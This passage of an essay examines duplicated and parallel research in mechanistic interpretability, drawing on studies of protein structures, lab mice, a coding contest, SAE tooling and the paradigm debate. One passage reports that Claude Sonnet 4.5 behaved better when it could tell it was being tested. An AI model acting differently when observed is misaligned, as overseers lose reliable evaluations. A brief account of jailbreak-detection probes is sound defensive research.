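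In a survey experiment that went beyond structural biology, Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields about hypothetical projects and varied the descriptions at random. Respondents expected more competition for projects with more potential. When they believed competition was intense, they said they would work faster and carry out fewer quality checks. These answers are about imagined projects, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the competitive ones were harder.

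Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein used an estimate of $120,000 per repeat and put the cost of improving these hurried structures since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. Racing can therefore cause duplication both when teams work on the same structure in parallel and when someone later has to repeat a poor result.

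### One right answer

Hill and Stein chose to study structural biology because there is close to one right answer for a protein's structure. They contrast it with economics, where two papers on the effect of raising the minimum wage may study different places with different methods, so the first doesn't necessarily scoop the second.

Mechanistic interpretability has problems of both kinds. Two teams that ask which features a model uses to add 36 and 59 could find the same pathways, just as two laboratories can find the same protein fold. But the teams' dictionaries and labels might differ, and no archive scores the similarity of their results. Exact duplicates are probably less common than in structural biology, and partial overlaps, where each team's version includes something the other's lacks, are probably more common.

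In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said that they rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication, which leaves several months in which a second team can finish without knowing about the first. Machine-learning researchers often post papers as soon as they have written them, so the gap is much shorter. If Irvine had posted its structure on the day it deposited it, Leiden would have had a week's warning. The two projects would still have duplicated each other just as much, but Hill and Stein's main rule would no longer have counted them as a race. A similar count in interpretability would have to rely on when teams started work, which few papers report.

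So the 5 per cent figure can't serve as an estimate for interpretability, and it isn't clear whether it would be too high or too low. It also comes from a field where nearly everyone already had the same method, and learning what sharing does requires cases where access changed.

### Cheaper access to laboratory mice

Biologists use genetically engineered mice to study what particular genes do. Like a trained sparse autoencoder, such a mouse is a research tool that one laboratory makes and others can use to study their own questions. In the late 1990s, agreements by the US National Institutes of Health made certain engineered mice cheaper for academics to obtain but did not affect other mice.

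Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference to study the effect of openness. Each mouse in their sample was linked to a scientific paper, so they could follow the later research that built on it. They compared the change in follow-on research for mice covered by the agreements with the change for other mice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that follow-on papers per mouse rose from 10 to 16 a year in the first group and from 10 to 12 in the second. The estimated effect of openness would be the extra 4 papers, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This comparison avoids counting growth that affected all mouse research alike as an effect of the agreements.

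Follow-on research increased significantly, largely from researchers exploring a wider range of directions. The published version adds that new researchers entered the field and that scientists did not create fewer new mice, a decline that might have occurred if openness had reduced the reward for making them.

Cheaper mice brought in more researchers but also spread them over more problems, so duplication could have increased or decreased. Murray and colleagues measured the variety of the research that followed, and a more varied literature can still contain many pairs of teams working on the same thing. Their result is evidence against the view that giving everyone the same tool makes everyone do the same research.

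### A contest with open solutions

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran an experiment in which people shared unfinished work. They gave 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, two weeks to work on a problem from Harvard Medical School, which was to write a program that could annotate many genetic sequences quickly and accurately. Participants could submit as many versions as they liked, and a computer scored each one.

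Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups of equal size and similar skill. In the closed group, people could see one another's scores but not their programs. In the open group, everyone could read every program as soon as it was submitted. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each of the 654 submissions used, and each distinct combination counted as a separate approach.

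| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Participants in the open group borrowed heavily from each other. Of the 33 who submitted a program, 30 looked at other people's, and on average they looked at 34 each. They reported 10 hours of work, compared with 14 in the closed group. As a group they tried 30 per cent fewer approaches than the closed group, yet produced the best program by a wide margin. Most of them stayed close to the best score so far and improved together, while individual scores in the closed group rose and fell with little relation to one another.

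The open group tried fewer approaches in total, but it also made far fewer submissions, and it tried more approaches per submission than the closed group. The lower total therefore doesn't prove that people converged. The distribution of submissions is better evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani add up the squared share of submissions that used each approach (Σ pᵢ² in the previous section). The sum was 0.099 in the closed group and 0.149 in the open one, so two submissions picked at random were about 50% more likely to use the same approach when programs were public.

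The number of rivals each person faced may have changed much less. If participants were spread over approaches in the same proportions as their submissions, someone in the closed group would have had about 4.4 rivals using the same approach (45 × 0.099), and someone in the open group about 4.8 (32 × 0.149). Openness made people more concentrated but also discouraged some from taking part, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

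The experiment tried each arrangement only once. Because people in the open group influenced one another, a single good program in the first few days might have steered the whole group. The mixed group offers some reassurance, because it fell between the other two on most measures. The rewards also differed. In the closed group, the whole weekly prize fund of $1,000 went to the five best programs, while in the open group, half of it went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell argues that the open group's lower payments for final solutions, and the closed group's lack of credit for helping others, make it difficult to say what caused the results.

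Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that open contests generally produce better solutions. The open group did well on a problem where people could steadily improve a program that already worked. The Innovation Growth Lab's summary of their experiment suggests that keeping solutions secret until the end may be better when nobody has a workable one yet, because it encourages people to test a wider range of ideas.

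### Why sharing had opposite effects

Sharing led to more varied work with the mice and less varied work in the contest. One likely reason is that a mouse is a tool for studying many questions, while a high-scoring program is already an answer to the one question everyone in the contest is working on. The easiest way to beat that program is to change it slightly.

Everyone in the contest also had to write the same program, so they could differ only in their methods, which became more alike. The biologists could respond to cheaper mice by asking new questions. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a related paper by Aghion, Murray and their co-authors, gives this freedom an important role in its model, where researchers who control their own agenda open up new lines of research. The two results are therefore compatible, since a shared tool can make a field's methods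 more uniform while making its questions more varied. That would support the claim that methods converged and weaken the claim that convergence raised duplication.

Sharing also affected participation differently in the mouse and programming studies. The agreements removed a cost that had kept some researchers from using the mice, and new people began working with them. Taking part in the contest was already free, so opening the programs removed no such barrier, and fewer people submitted anything. The mouse researchers also had years to develop a new direction, while the programmers had two weeks and a public ranking. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, they can't show how much each difference mattered.

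Interpretability tools can resemble either case. A public set of sparse autoencoders is like the mice when one team uses it to study how a model handles grammar and another to study arithmetic. Published code for a new kind of sparse autoencoder is more like a program in the contest when several teams are trying to improve the same measure of reconstruction and sparsity. If the comparison holds, parallel results should be more common among improvements to the tools than among findings made with them, except where many teams study the same behaviour in the same model.

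## How far methods converged, and whether that is a paradigm

Whether interpretability is more like the mouse studies or the programming contest matters only if its researchers came to share tools. A series of free releases between 2022 and 2025 made sharing much easier.

### What newcomers no longer had to build

Researchers who study the inside of a language model need code that can record and change its activations while it runs. Developers lay out their models differently, so code written for one often fails on another. TransformerLens, a free library whose repository dates from August 2022, removed much of the work of adapting code to each model. According to its *Getting Started* page, users can run the same analysis on a different model by changing the model's name. Its developers told beginners that the field was young and small, with many open problems and a low bar for entry.

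Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 954 GitHub stars (bookmarks added by users) and 216 copies of the code for TransformerLens in May 2024. These counts are evidence that researchers shared software, but not that they shared a method. For example, the library's *Gallery* of research includes a 2023 study that didn't use sparse autoencoders. It examined grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

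SAELens made SAEs easier to work with, as TransformerLens had done for activations. It was first released in about April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page. In the project description, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the developer wrote that the library's main value would be in letting people with little expertise train SAEs. Users could load a pre-trained SAE for GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, in about one line of code. They could also train their own from an example that specified the model, the layer, the text, the sparsity penalty and a dictionary of 49,152 features. Recommended settings save newcomers a lot of trial and error, but they also give many of them the same starting point.

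In its second month or so, SAELens had 2,577 downloads, or about 600 a week. The *sae-lens* page on depscope, a similar index, lists 18,241 a week in May 2026, about thirty times as many. The number of users probably grew much less, because automated systems also download packages and people download them again when new versions appear. SAELens released new versions often, and piwheels' *sae-lens* page lists four in five days of July 2025. SAELens also requires TransformerLens, so people who install SAELens usually get both.

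Even with good software, training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive. In 2024, Google DeepMind spared other teams that cost by releasing Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In October of that year, *Llama Scope* added SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with millions of features in total. A thorough analysis often needs SAEs at several places in a model, so a team with little money had good reason to study a model that already had them. These collections may therefore have concentrated research on a few models as well as on one method.

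Neuronpedia lets visitors type a sentence into its website and see which features respond, without installing anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provided a common set of tests, along with a page on Neuronpedia for comparing hundreds of public SAEs. Designers of a new SAE no longer had to invent their own evaluation, and they could all see the scores they had to beat. Anthropic's circuit-tracing library, also from 2025, let people make attribution graphs without writing their own code to trace and prune them.

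### How fast the field grew

These releases made it easier to join a field that was growing quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted the topics of 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The last column below is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability papers | All papers | Per 1,000 papers |
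|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 5.1 |

The 2025 papers appeared at three of the five conferences, and there were 3.7 times as many as the year before. The conferences grew by about 38 per cent that year, which accounts for only a small part of the increase.

Khanbayov and Kurban assigned topics with a program that picks out key phrases from each paper's title, and from the authors' own keywords where the conference provides them, then merges variants of a phrase under one label. A paper with a title such as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, which doesn't contain the words "mechanistic interpretability", could go uncounted unless its authors chose the term as a keyword. The count would also rise without any change in research if more authors began to use the term for work they would have done anyway.

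The count also leaves out workshops, where new topics often start, and anything that never went to a conference. That is a serious gap in this field. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Circuit Tracing* on its own website, and other teams announce important results on forums. The gap is probably large, because the three years in the table add up to 140 papers on all of mechanistic interpretability, hardly more than the 138 SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed in language processing alone. (Their survey runs into 2026, so the two totals don't cover the same period.)

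Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the field could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this partly on a set of signs that a topic is about to grow rapidly. When they applied the same signs to data from 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics they flagged later tripled, so the forecast deserves caution.

This growth means there were more teams, but it isn't evidence that their methods converged. Khanbayov and Kurban don't break the topic down by method, and a survey that includes only SAE studies can't show how much other work there was.

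### A leading team changes course

The best available evidence of convergence comes from researchers who took part in it and later regretted some of it. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind once had two main goals, to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that they were giving this research lower priority. They wrote that much of the interpretability community had, like them, put a lot of energy into SAEs, and speculated that the field had over-invested. This is an informed impression rather than a count, but they had helped build the common tools and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

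Their decision followed an experiment on detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

score = w · x + b

from the activations x, with weights w and an offset b that it learns from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues compared this with a probe that used the SAE's feature strengths f(x) instead of x and gave a non-zero weight to only a few of them. They expected the SAE probe to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a handful of meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns in the training data.

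The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They were then tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The ordinary probe was almost perfect. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them well, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

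An ordinary probe also did worse when it received the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The SAEs did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues said the probing result alone would not have changed their plans, but other teams had found similar weaknesses around the same time.

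In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks in favour of solving particular safety problems. The paper advised researchers to choose a task on which they could measure success, try the simplest methods first, and design more complicated ones only if those failed. The team now thought it had spent much of 2024 improving the wrong measure. It had developed SAEs with better reconstruction at a given sparsity, without knowing how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

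The team's main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in some existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

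### Fewer SAEs, or a smaller share of them?

Other people kept using SAEs after DeepMind changed direction. Downloads of SAELens reached their highest recorded figure more than a year after the team stepped back, and the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues cites many studies from 2026. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind also kept SAEs as one tool among several. They still considered SAEs good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but preferred to build a dataset when the question was already clear.

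But a method can gain users in a growing field while its share falls, so the download figures are compatible with a peak around early 2025 but don't establish one. The field could also converge again, on different tools, if many teams took DeepMind's advice to begin with probes, steering and prompting.

SAEs had also become less alike. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe some designs that keep a fixed number of features for each input, others that learn a threshold for each feature, and others that arrange features in nested groups. In one test on artificial data with 128 known features, an SAE that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4 per cent of the known features, while the same type keeping 50 recovered 23.4 per cent. Two teams' dictionaries can therefore differ because of the SAE design as well as the training data.

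Researchers also had not settled what an SAE should be good at. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four questions that studies often conflate: whether an SAE recovers the features that are actually there, whether people can describe what each feature means, whether the model uses those features in its computation, and whether they help with a practical task. An SAE can do well on one and badly on another. In one comparison of ways to control which language a model writes in, a direction from the ordinary activations scored 84.5 and one from an SAE scored 42.3, though the two methods worked on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

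Researchers also disagreed about how useful SAEs are for classifying text, partly because they compared SAEs with different baselines. The apparent advantage of SAEs shrank somewhat when researchers processed the ordinary activations with equal care. By then, researchers shared common tools but still disagreed about how to evaluate them.

### Inherited from neuroscience

Kuhn's broad sense of "paradigm" covers standards as well as methods, so this disagreement might suggest that mechanistic interpretability has no paradigm. But Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) that the field had one from the start because it inherited almost everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks.

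He gives parallels between neuroscience and interpretability in concepts, methods and standards. Neuroscientists already thought that networks represent things and spread a representation over many neurons. To find out what a neuron does, interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate it most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in the visual system in 1959. Switching off part of a model to see what changes resembles cooling part of a brain. In both fields, researchers can publish a paper by showing that a particular neuron responds to a particular person, such as Jennifer Aniston in a human brain or Donald Trump in an artificial network.

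Within this inherited framework, Sharkey describes two "waves", or smaller paradigms with their own methods and standards. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that neural networks had any understandable structure, so finding some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons became the anomaly this approach could not handle. The second wave began in 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a detailed account of how such neurons could arise, and SAEs soon offered a practical way to deal with them.

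The second wave had its own puzzles, such as shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Several teams proposed corrections, which is the kind of work Kuhn expected in normal science. Other problems were harder to solve. A small dictionary misses features, but a large one breaks them into pieces, so there may be no size at which a dictionary contains the real units. The field also lacked a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thought the second wave had recently entered a crisis, and that the negative result from Smith and colleagues had finally triggered it. He added that some researchers felt this much less strongly, and that good work continued, including on attribution graphs.

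### Decomposing the parameters

Sharkey suggested that parameter decomposition, which he and others had been developing, might offer a way out. The method aims to split a network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of components. Each component should do one job and be as simple as possible, and the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input.

As a toy example, take a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weights are the sum of two components:

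[2 0; 0 3] = [2 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 3]

where a semicolon starts a new row. On the input (1, 0), the layer returns (2, 0). Removing the second component changes nothing, because this input doesn't use it. On (1, 1), the output is (2, 3) and both components are necessary. In a language model, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue. Researchers should then be able to remove it without affecting the model's output on unrelated text.

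The components must add up to the original weights, so unlike an SAE, they can't leave anything out. The approach also provides a definition of a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular component. These advantages were largely theoretical in June 2025. Sharkey acknowledged that the methods did not yet work reliably enough, or on large enough models, to show that they resolved the second wave's problems. He did not claim that they formed a third wave.

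Adam Shai, another neural network researcher, replied that parameter decomposition sounded much like the approach it was supposed to replace. He rewrote one of Sharkey's passages with "activation" in place of "parameter" and thought the argument worked about as well. If he is right, even if the field successfully adopts the new method, it will only have changed techniques within the same framework. Sharkey agreed that parameter decomposition kept most of the second wave's ideas, but still expected it to make concepts such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

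### The case that no good paradigm exists

People who call the field pre-paradigmatic usually care more about whether its ideas work than about where they came from. One such idea is that models represent features as directions. Suppose a team looks for a direction that corresponds to sarcasm. If it doesn't find one, its examples may have been poor, the model may have been too small to recognise sarcasm, or the model may represent sarcasm in some other way. If the team does find one, it can cite the idea as the explanation. An idea that fits either result gives researchers little guidance about what to expect next, and providing that guidance is a large part of what a paradigm is for.

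The commenter TsviBT made a related objection to Sharkey's choice of words, arguing that if "pre-paradigmatic" is wrong, people still need a term for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the questions that matter most. Shai suspected that most people had meant this all along, and wondered whether the disagreement was only semantic. He also asked what a typical researcher should do differently if Sharkey was right. Sharkey wasn't sure the answer would change much. He had already conceded that the matter was subjective, since someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

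Despite their different labels, both sides think that researchers share a set of ideas and methods, and both are dissatisfied with that set. Kuhn's stages don't easily settle their disagreement, because researchers argue about fundamentals both before a paradigm forms and when one is in crisis.

### What each view predicts

If Sharkey is right that interpretability already had a paradigm, the years 2023 to 2026 can't show what happens when a field acquires its first one. Projects from before 2023 also aren't a clean baseline, because researchers who had inherited the same ideas from neuroscience could already have been duplicating one another's work or repeating what neuroscientists had done decades earlier. On this view, the period covers the rise of a smaller paradigm and perhaps the start of its decline. If convergence on that paradigm caused duplication, the duplication rate should have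 risen after 2022 and begun to fall some time after the crisis of 2025.

If the field has no adequate paradigm, researchers in these years were sharing software without agreeing on what they were trying to explain, and duplication should follow the tools more closely than the ideas. It should have increased after SAELens and Gemma Scope appeared in 2024, mostly among projects that used them, even though the theory of superposition had been public since 2022. With only a few years of data, it is hard to tell whether duplication followed the tools or the ideas, particularly as the number of papers nearly quadrupled in one of those years. The dates when teams began their projects would help, because two teams that started on the same SAE design in early 2023 can't have got the idea from a library released a year later.

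## Rediscovery and parallel results before the tools were shared

Interpretability researchers were complaining about duplicated work before SAELens or Gemma Scope existed. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that people who studied interpretability for AI safety kept repeating what others had already done. He described them as a small community, connected by personal ties and an online forum, that often told newcomers to start a project rather than read the literature. This community's work made up a significant part of only 4 of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability that he had co-written.

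Casper's main example was the polysemantic neuron. Safety researchers had used the terms "polysemantic" and "superposition" since about 2020. By his account, other machine-learning researchers had studied much the same problem as "entanglement" since 2012, and a 2016 paper had already described word embeddings as superpositions of several meanings. He also pointed to a 2022 design in which neurons in the same layer compete to be active, which makes them easier to interpret. AlexNet, an image model from 2012, had already used a form of this competition. His third example was a method for detecting from a model's activations when it says something untrue. Its inventors gave it a new name, but Casper considered it a kind of probing and thought they had neglected earlier work on probes.

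A team rediscovers a result only if it doesn't know the earlier one, so not all of this is rediscovery. Casper himself thought that the researchers who popularised "polysemantic" had known about the work on entanglement but had not engaged with it much. If so, they renamed a problem, and the rediscovery would have come later, among readers who learned only the new name and so never found the older papers.

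### The case for reframing

Some readers thought Casper was too quick to call work duplicated. One asked for an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments, and argued that groups often share a general idea but much less often do the same technical work. By this reader's standard, the 2016 paper on word embeddings duplicates *Toy Models of Superposition* only if it also examined when a network starts to store extra features.

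Another reader defended reinvention. People don't work out everything that follows from what they know, so describing an old problem in new terms can make a solution easier to see. Working out a result independently also teaches people how to get such results, which reading the answer may not.

Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but didn't think that describing entanglement as superposition had been. The two vocabularies had confused him, and he thought research on entanglement had produced useful methods for building interpretable models, while the safety community had produced none. Later that year, the idea of superposition led Bricken and colleagues to their sparse autoencoders. This is some evidence that the reframing was productive, although sparse autoencoders also drew on much older research on sparse coding.

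### One method or two?

A reader of Casper's post suggested another example. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published a method called causal scrubbing. It resembled causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others at Stanford had been developing for some years. Both methods test an explanation of a network by copying activations from one run into another.

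Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that one group of its neurons computes the sum of the first two. The network returns 6 for the input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). To test this explanation with the Stanford method, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but gives that group of neurons the activations it had on (4, 5, 6). The group should now represent 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and records how often the network gives the predicted answer. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers used an early version of the method in 2020 to study how transformers handle negation, and papers in 2021 and 2022 developed the theory.

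Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is correct. In the same example, the researcher replaces the group's activations on 1, 2, 3 with those from 0, 3, 8, because the first two numbers add to 3 in both cases. If the output is no longer 6, the neurons carry information that the explanation left out. The full algorithm, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests a claim about what information is present at every part of the model and how the parts combine it. It also treats each path from input to output separately, so different paths can receive activations from different inputs.

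Readers disagreed about whether these were the same method. One listed four differences but judged the methods to be different implementations of a single idea. Someone else then pointed out that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed most of those differences. The first reader later decided that the choice of swaps separated the methods more than it had first seemed to.

In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (June 2023), Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev found that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects. For example, if an explanation claims that every detail of the input matters everywhere in the network, there are no swaps that should be harmless, so causal scrubbing has nothing to test and accepts the explanation automatically. But causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in one test, so it catches some errors that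 the Stanford procedure misses. Garriga-Alonso had helped to invent causal scrubbing, so the comparison was not entirely disinterested, but anyone can check the examples. Jenner and colleagues also wrote that the similar approaches had arisen mostly independently.

One of the causal scrubbing authors responded to the charge of rediscovery. He or she said the team had known the Stanford work well before writing its post, thought its own method differed in important ways, and had forgotten to cite the earlier papers.

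According to this reply, the team knew the Stanford papers "before writing the post", which leaves at least three possibilities. The team may have known the papers when it devised causal scrubbing, in which case the method is follow-on work with a missing reference. It may have devised the method first and read the papers before writing it up, in which case it rediscovered at least the shared part. Or the methods may differ enough that there was no duplication. Someone who compared only the original publications would see two similar algorithms and no citation, and would probably record a rediscovery. A rediscovery can also be mistaken for follow-on work if a team finds an earlier paper just before publishing and adds a reference.

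### Two communities studying the same models

Casper worked on AI safety himself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give a similar account from the perspective of natural language processing (NLP). In about 2016, NLP researchers began publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about grammar. This research had a popular workshop by 2018 and its own track at a main conference by 2020.

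Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while studying image models. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach new and important in computer vision. But in 2021 the researchers around Olah turned to language models, where other researchers were already relating models' behaviour to particular neurons, layers and attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer).

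The two groups had little chance to notice each other. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help people build dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing, and mechanistic interpretability researchers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Popular introductions to the field started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to look for earlier work.

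Copying activations between runs is usually called *activation patching*. A widely read guide credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of them by Geiger's group. By 2023, researchers were calling closely related operations activation patching, interchange interventions and resampling ablations, so anyone who searched for one name could easily miss work that used the others.

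Much of the evidence for rediscovery in this history comes from social-media posts by NLP researchers complaining that someone had reinvented their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both contributed to the older literature, so they were well placed to recognise repeats but also had an interest in who got credit. Neither they nor Casper count how many projects repeated earlier results, so the field has no pre-2023 duplication rate to compare with later years.

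Researchers in the same community also duplicated each other's results. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that in 2019 several teams of NLP researchers concurrently found a relationship between grammar and attention in BERT models, which many in the field were then studying. The evidence was correlational in two papers and causal in a third.

### Function vectors and task vectors

A better-documented parallel result dates from October 2023, before SAE software was common. A language model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" will often continue with "Yellow". It infers from two examples that the task is to name a colour, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Two teams, one at Northeastern University and the other at Tel Aviv University and Google, found that a model can represent such a task as a single vector. Researchers can extract this vector and use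 it to make the model perform the task without examples.

For *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models a prompt with examples of a task and saved the activations at the final arrow, partway through the layers. They ended the prompt with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", so that these activations, the task vector, would describe the task and not a particular question. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the activations at the arrow with the saved ones. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models had with examples, while the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent with neither examples nor the vector. The vector could also override examples. When a model saw past-tense examples but received the vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

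Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a similar experiment. They averaged the activations at the end of many prompts for the same task and added the average to the model's activations on a new word. This worked a little, so they looked for the attention heads that carried the information. They gave the model prompts with scrambled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on proper examples, and measured

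effect of a head = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it).

In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on proper examples of it:

v_t = Σ ā_t(head).

With no examples in the prompt, adding this vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. Adding the simpler average raised it to only 9.5 per cent. The tests included only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Some of the vectors could also be combined. For example, the model named the capital of the last country in a list when given the vector for "capital of the first country in the list", plus the one for "copy the last item", minus the one for "copy the first item".

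The papers share their main finding but not all their results. Only Todd and colleagues identified the heads and combined the vectors, and only Hendel and colleagues tested a vector against conflicting examples. Their most similar experiments also gave very different figures, perhaps because one team overwrote the activations and the other added to them. Under a strict definition of sameness, these might count as two findings, but the definition used here depends on the main finding, so this is a parallel result.

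On their project website, Todd and colleagues call Hendel and colleagues' discovery independent and note that both preprints appeared on the same day, so neither team could have learned of the result from the other's preprint while doing the work. Hendel and colleagues published at a conference that December, and Todd and colleagues published at another in 2024. Neither team reports in its paper when it started the work or mentions any contact with the other.

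It's less clear how many teams were involved. Hendel and colleagues don't mention the Northeastern work, but they name a third paper, by Jack Merullo and others, as concurrent work on a similar phenomenon. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead lists function vectors and another team's "in-context vectors" as concurrent with task vectors. Depending on which lists one follows, two, three or four teams reached a similar result.

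Both teams used activation patching, which was at least three years old by then, and tested GPT-J on some of the same tasks, such as finding antonyms and naming capital cities. Neither needed an SAE. A common technique and a freely available model made the experiment easy to try. But in-context learning was also a popular puzzle, and two teams might have solved it at about the same time even with different methods. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

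### Opposite effects of sharing

The rediscoveries that Casper and the NLP researchers complained about happened mostly because people used different terms and published in different places, so they missed results that had been available for years. The two vector teams, by contrast, worked on the same question with the same technique. Reading more of the literature wouldn't have prevented the duplication, because neither result had been published yet.

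Shared tools could therefore reduce rediscovery even if they make parallel results more common. People who use the same software tend to learn the same terms and can find one another's papers more easily. The communities were already coming together as the tools spread. Mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences, and Casper, Geiger, Garriga-Alonso and Todd all co-authored the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

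Suppose, using invented numbers, that rediscoveries fell from 10 to 3 of every 100 projects after the tools spread, while projects with a parallel result rose from 4 to 8. If no project falls into both groups, the total share of duplicated projects fell from 14 to 11 per cent, even though the duplication rate as defined here, which counts only parallel results, doubled. Researchers would probably notice the rise in parallel results more than the fall in rediscoveries, because a team that gets scooped usually finds out within weeks, while a team that repeats a forgotten paper may never know.

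## Parallel results among the people building the tools

If SAE designers resemble the programmers in the contest, parallel results should be most common among improvements to the tools. Three groups of results from September 2023 to February 2025 have enough dates and acknowledgements to show how close the teams were, what earlier work they had in common, and how much they duplicated.

### Two SAE papers in autumn 2023

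In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three co-authors posted a paper on SAEs trained on language models. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Both teams' main finding was that people can often interpret the features an SAE extracts from a language model.

The designs were nearly the same as well. Cunningham's team computed

x̂ = Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic computed

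x̂ = Vᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) + c.

Cunningham's version uses one matrix, W, both to detect the features and to rebuild the activations from them, so the weights are *tied*. Anthropic's version rebuilds the activations with a separate matrix, V, and has one more offset.

Separate encoder and decoder weights help when two features have overlapping directions. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the two features never occur together, and the offsets are zero. When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, a tied encoder scores the features at 0.6 and 1, so the first wrongly appears active. An untied encoder can learn the weights (1, −0.75) for the first feature, which give a score of 1 when the first feature is present at strength 1 and 0 when the second is. Cunningham's team knew of this advantage but disagreed about whether it was worth having. One member thought tied weights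 were closer to how the model's own layers would read a feature.

The teams also studied different parts of different models. Cunningham's team worked on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues worked on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. Strictly speaking, these are findings about two different things. But both papers presented the SAE as a general method, and as findings about that method they are one parallel result with two pieces of evidence.

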